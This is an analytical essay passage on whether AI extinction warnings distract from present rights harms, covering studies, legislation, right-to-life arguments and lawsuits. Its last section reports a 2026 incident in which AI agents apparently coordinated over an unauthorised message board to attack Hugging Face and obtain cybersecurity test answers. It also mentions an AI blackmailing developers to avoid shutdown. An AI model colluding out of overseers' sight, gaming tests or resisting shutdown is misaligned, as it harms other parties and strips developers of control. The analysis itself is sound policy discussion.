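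In Britain, opinion among rights specialists has moved towards new law. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights said in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that the existing legal framework was "ill-equipped" to prevent or respond to a range of risks. Its chair, Alex Sobel, asked for a single AI regulator with power to enforce its rules. On 1 December, ten signatories, including the heads of Big Brother Watch and the Public Law Project, used Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) to ask the prime minister for an AI Bill, an independent oversight body and ratification of the Council of Europe convention. None of them mentioned extinction. They care about the same harms as Alegre, but they want new legal measures that she thought Britain could do without.

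### New positions in 2025 and 2026

By September 2025, at least one critical organisation, the European research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, had stopped dismissing long-term risks. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that the group takes these risks seriously, but they reject a sole focus on artificial general intelligence (hypothetical systems with general cognitive abilities).

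They mainly criticize longtermism, which they define as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. They explain that if even a 1% chance of extinction is multiplied by a practically infinite number of future people, no harm to people alive today can outweigh the result. They object that the 1% comes from collecting experts' opinions, not from repeated trials like the odds of a coin toss. They also say that basic rights do not belong in such a calculation, because benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation. And they suspect longtermists of overlooking slower routes to disaster, in which rights violations erode democracy until societies can no longer cooperate against any threat.

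This is a good objection to the argument that extinction matters because it would prevent trillions of future lives. But killing everyone now alive would violate the right to life, even if we don't count future people.

Domino and Weedon restated the older objection on 23 September 2026, after two weeks in which leaders of the top laboratories had warned of runaway systems and even extinction. They argue that companies and officials treat risk as something located inside a model, which leaves responsibility to the laboratories and their technical experts and neglects questions of rights and remedy. In the Hugging Face case, reporters wrote of a "rogue" agent and "out-of-control AI", although people had designed and configured the experiment. Alegre similarly argues that talk of robot rights lets makers disown their machines, but she has not applied the idea to warnings about catastrophe,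 as Domino and Weedon do.

Volker Türk, the UN's rights chief, took the opposite view that month. He told the Human Rights Council that AI could pose an "existential threat to humanity" and that an AI that blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off is too powerful, according to New Vision's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity', says UN rights chief* (2026). He also said that delay "only benefits the massive tech companies, their owners and enablers". Alegre makes the same complaint about delay, but Türk responded by calling for international red lines, as Stanciuc reports in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026).

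Some campaigners had already joined forces. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) appeared in March, after a series of workshops and a final meeting in New Orleans that Hardin (2026) describes in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*. Its endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the consumer group Public Citizen, as well as three groups that worry about extinction, the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI and ControlAI. Yoshua Bengio endorsed it, and so did Megan Garcia, who sued Character.AI after her son's death.

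The campaign's principles call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for it. They also call for companies to test whether chatbots increase suicidal thoughts before releasing them, as they would test a drug. Other principles rule out legal personhood for AI and call for criminal penalties for executives responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children. Alegre has argued for similar measures, but neither she nor Amnesty, Access Now or AlgorithmWatch was among the endorsers in May 2026. Their absence may mean very little, since the campaign was largely American.

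The coalition is good evidence that people can hold both concerns at once. It is weaker evidence about their priorities, because endorsers did not have to rank its 33 principles. The teachers' union and the extinction campaigners will find out how far they agree on priorities when a legislature has time for only one of their bills.

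## Does concern about extinction take attention away from present harms?

The distraction argument is a claim about cause and effect. In June 2023 the editors of Nature told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes. If they were right that such talk is a distraction, the warnings of that spring should have made the public worry less about present harms, or led legislators and funders to do less about them. Few people who argued over this in 2023 offered data. Some data now exists, and it is much better on public opinion than on legislation or funding.

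### Five headlines and a questionnaire

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick whichever result looks best afterwards.

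One group of participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a catastrophic risk. Another group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

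The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment they raised the rating of AI's capability to cause those harms by 0.18 points, though the third experiment gave only weak support for this. Participants thought present harms were much more likely than existential ones, but expected both to matter about equally if they happened. It is strange to think extinction would matter no more than present harms, which suggests that some participants did not take the question very literally.

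One result did favour the distraction argument. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of hypotheses tested, this difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not appear in the third and largest experiment, so it was probably due to chance.

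A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, overstates the result when it cites the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In the University of Zurich announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. Her participants read a few headlines once, while critics complain about years of coverage. Participants could also rate both bias and extinction a nine, whereas a parliamentary committee has to divide limited time between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence and notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

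Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want people to engage with AI policy, give another reason to doubt that the public is distracted. They argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, talk of extinction rarely holds the public's attention long enough to take it away from other issues, so any serious distraction would have to be among officials and funders.

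### Laws, summits and grants

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the distraction argument as a causal chain and tests each link. In this version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. These effects then distract from present harms.

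Swoboda and colleagues conclude that claims that talk of extinction has these effects are "largely unsupported". Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Executives already had money and access. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues allow that some distraction is possible, since cleaning bias out of training data might be a priority for one kind of risk but useless against another.

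Their verdict seems fair, though some of the evidence is thin. For example, they cite Google's chief executive calling his company's inaccurate AI images "unacceptable", which mostly shows that companies want to avoid embarrassment. Risto Uuk, one of the authors, works at the Future of Life Institute.

For broader trends they lean on an analysis that someone working in AI governance had posted online in late 2023. Its author admitted to being closer to the AI safety side and considered each of its five kinds of evidence weak on its own:

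- **Policy.** President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses alongside larger risks.
- **Searches.** Google searches for well-known AI ethics researchers and organisations mostly held steady or rose after the warnings. In a simple statistical model, interest in existential risk went with slightly less interest in copyright, but for most topics the model found no clear effect.
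- **Followers.** Prominent AI ethics advocates gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before.
- **Grants.** In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, after giving it $570,000 over five years in 2021.
- **Environmentalism.** People seldom complain that climate change distracts from litter or habitat loss. The author thought this comparison shaky, because hardly anyone who cares about the present effects of climate change doubts the future ones.

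None of this shows what would have happened without the warnings. ChatGPT raised interest in almost everything to do with AI, so AI ethics groups could have gained followers and money, but less than they otherwise would have. Foundations also take months to decide on grants, so a proper test of the warnings' effect on funding would need several more years of figures for both kinds of work.

The same analysis contains one good piece of evidence for the critics. At the Bletchley summit, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and only one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers replied that existing national and international processes were better suited to dealing with present harms. That is a reasonable defence of one summit, provided those processes do address the harms.

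The most telling evidence on legislation comes from people who worry about extinction. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) complain that governments regulate AI piecemeal, covering issues such as privacy, discrimination and consumer safety but leaving out extinction. Their complaint covers the European Union's AI Act, the Council of Europe's convention and the laws of American states. Druzin signed the extinction statement. If the statement was meant to draw legislators away from present harms, it had failed badly by early 2025.

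Lawmakers have since addressed both present harms and catastrophic risks. In the autumn of 2025, Newsom signed California's companion chatbot law within weeks of another law that requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. In Britain, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said that they must not distract policymakers.

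This evidence bears on Alegre's claim about attention, but hardly on her more specific claim that calls for new global rules delay the use of existing ones. Testing that claim would require finding regulators who held back from enforcing a law because they expected a treaty or a new agency, and no one could identify them from the surveys or search data.

### Do both kinds of harm have the same causes?

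In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, the volunteers who defended the extinction statement in TIME argue that society doesn't have to choose between addressing present harms and addressing extinction risk (Brauner and Chan, 2023). They trace both to two causes: nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably do what their makers intend, and companies compete to release them with little accountability. They give the example of an American system meant to direct health care to the patients who needed it most. It used past spending as a measure of need, and because the health system had spent less on Black patients, it discriminated against them. Brauner and Chan fear that a far more capable system could similarly pursue the wrong goal, and that people could no longer correct it.

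They propose independent audits, human oversight of critical decisions, public monitoring of large amounts of computing power, and more spending on safety. Alegre could support much of this, including their wish to keep AI out of lethal autonomous weapons, but she would like their proposed international standards body less.

Common causes make cooperation easier, but they do not settle what to do first. Brauner and Chan also cite the Dutch tax authority, which used AI risk profiles and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. Monitoring computing power would not have helped those families, who needed a quick appeal and an official willing to question the risk profile, the sort of remedy Alegre has in mind. Brauner and Chan accept that the two kinds of work sometimes differ.

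*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the political and social damage from today's AI could make other existential risks worse. On that view, someone who enforces the law against present harms also slightly reduces the risk of extinction, whether or not she believes in that risk.

### Convenient warnings

Alegre suspects that hype benefits AI companies. Brauner and Chan answer that most signatories of the extinction statement were academics who did not work for industry. Their answer helps address the concern about motive, but motive doesn't determine whether the warning is true. Companies can profit from fear of a real danger, though their interest is a good reason to check their claims against independent sources.

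The distraction argument is convenient for some companies too. Its supporters, according to Swoboda and colleagues, include Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere. Both extinction warnings and the distraction argument can serve commercial interests, but that doesn't make either one false.

Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that companies would gain much by frightening people, since fear invites regulation. They cite a complaint that OpenAI whistleblowers made to the American securities regulator in 2024, alleging that the company's agreements stopped employees from reporting safety risks. A company that wanted to advertise its dangers would be unlikely to stop employees from reporting them. Still, executives might welcome vague talk about the power of future systems but object when an employee reports a specific fault in a current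 one. Alegre's suspicion therefore still applies to which dangers companies choose to discuss.

### Does the right to life cover extinction?

Druzin and colleagues challenge Alegre by arguing that human rights law already obliges states to regulate AI because of the risk of extinction. They start from the same positive obligations that she uses, which require a state to protect life even when the threat comes from a natural disaster. Her example of stray dogs in Bucharest would also fit their argument.

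The hard question is how certain a threat must be before states have a duty to protect people from it. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a case about police protection, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of "a real and immediate risk" to someone's life. The risk of extinction by AI would probably fail that test. Druzin and colleagues reply that courts are less strict about dangerous activities such as running a waste site or a reservoir near people's homes, where the duty exists before anything goes wrong. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, said that states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life.

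They then add the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying prevention when harm may be serious and irreversible. States would therefore have to assess the risks of AI development, license and supervise it, and hold developers responsible.

The argument is ingenious, but it goes somewhat beyond the cases. Engineers know how reservoirs flood, whereas experts disagree about whether AI could cause extinction at all. The UN committee endorsed precaution for environmental threats, and Druzin and colleagues extend it to AI by analogy. They also rely on *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, in which the committee considered rising seas ten to fifteen years ahead. The committee found violations of other rights in that case but not of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act. Druzin and colleagues also want developers to have to prove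 that their systems are safe, though they concede that this reading of the precautionary principle lacks enough international support.

The Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse has long asked human rights scholars to look further ahead. In *Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence*, he calls it urgent to put the arrival of superior machines on the agenda, while noting that technology already threatens rights in other ways. In *Human Rights, Artificial Intelligence and Heideggerian Technoskepticism*, Risse (2019) worries less about extinction than about an economy in which the rich no longer need most other people, and about how to treat machines that may deserve moral consideration, perhaps even human rights protection. He thinks more social justice now is the best preparation for both. Alegre could accept that advice, though she and Risse would disagree about robot rights.

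Dawes, in *The future of human rights*, doubts that existing institutions are adequate. He describes a 2021 conference in Geneva where Russia, the United States, India and Israel blocked negotiations on autonomous weapons before they began. This supports Alegre's doubts about new treaties, but it should also worry anyone who relies on existing treaties. Dawes accepts that believing in human rights institutions can strengthen them, and he considers the work of people who believe in them crucial.

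Alegre does not answer arguments like these in her remarks on AI apocalypse, so her best reply has to be reconstructed. She could accept most of what Druzin and colleagues say. The duty they describe would bind each state now, under treaties it has already signed, and a government could meet it through domestic licensing, inspections and liability. Her point about existing law would then extend to extinction risk. She could add that a state's duty is clearest where its knowledge is best, so a government that knows children have died after using companion chatbots cannot excuse inaction by citing its work on a less certain danger.

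Alegre could hardly reject precaution, since she cites the ban on subliminal advertising as a precedent, and that ban was adopted before there was proof. But once she accepts a legal duty to guard against extinction, she can no longer treat talk of it as a mere distraction. Druzin and colleagues say precaution also requires states to cooperate, and cooperation is hard to avoid here because one country's licences do not bind a laboratory in another. She would then need some of the international arrangements she distrusts.

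### The Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 made it harder for critics to say that loss of control over AI was mostly hypothetical, as they fairly could before then. OpenAI let outside investigators spend a total of six days on its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes how OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack over several days. OpenAI published its own findings the same day, though Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the company still had not disclosed some things.

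Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. That is far less serious than extinction, but one of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot". AI systems had acted together against their developer's wishes and harmed another company. The attack was therefore both a present harm and a small example of what the extinction warnings were about. The argument that those warnings distract from present harms depends on treating the two as separate.

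On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance, which protects rights that a community shares. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and failed to monitor its experiments. According to the complaint, the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

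This is close to what Alegre has been saying. Bonta needed neither a global convention nor a special law on superintelligence to bring a case about AI agents escaping human control. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Neither Sam Altman's signature on the extinction statement nor the company's reply to the suit will make it easier to deny that the attack was foreseeable. A spokesperson told Boone that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified, and that the company had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

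No court has yet ruled on the claims, and the penalties may be trivial. Bonta wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, although courts can count violations in other ways. He also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations.

The court orders Bonta seeks matter more. A judge who found a public nuisance could require OpenAI to change how it works before anything worse happened, so old law can help prevent harm. But the state sued only after the attack, and a lawsuit is a slow way to stop agents that need two and a half days to act. If Bonta wins, a judge in San Francisco may have to decide how a laboratory should test its most capable models, without the specialist staff a dedicated regulator would have.
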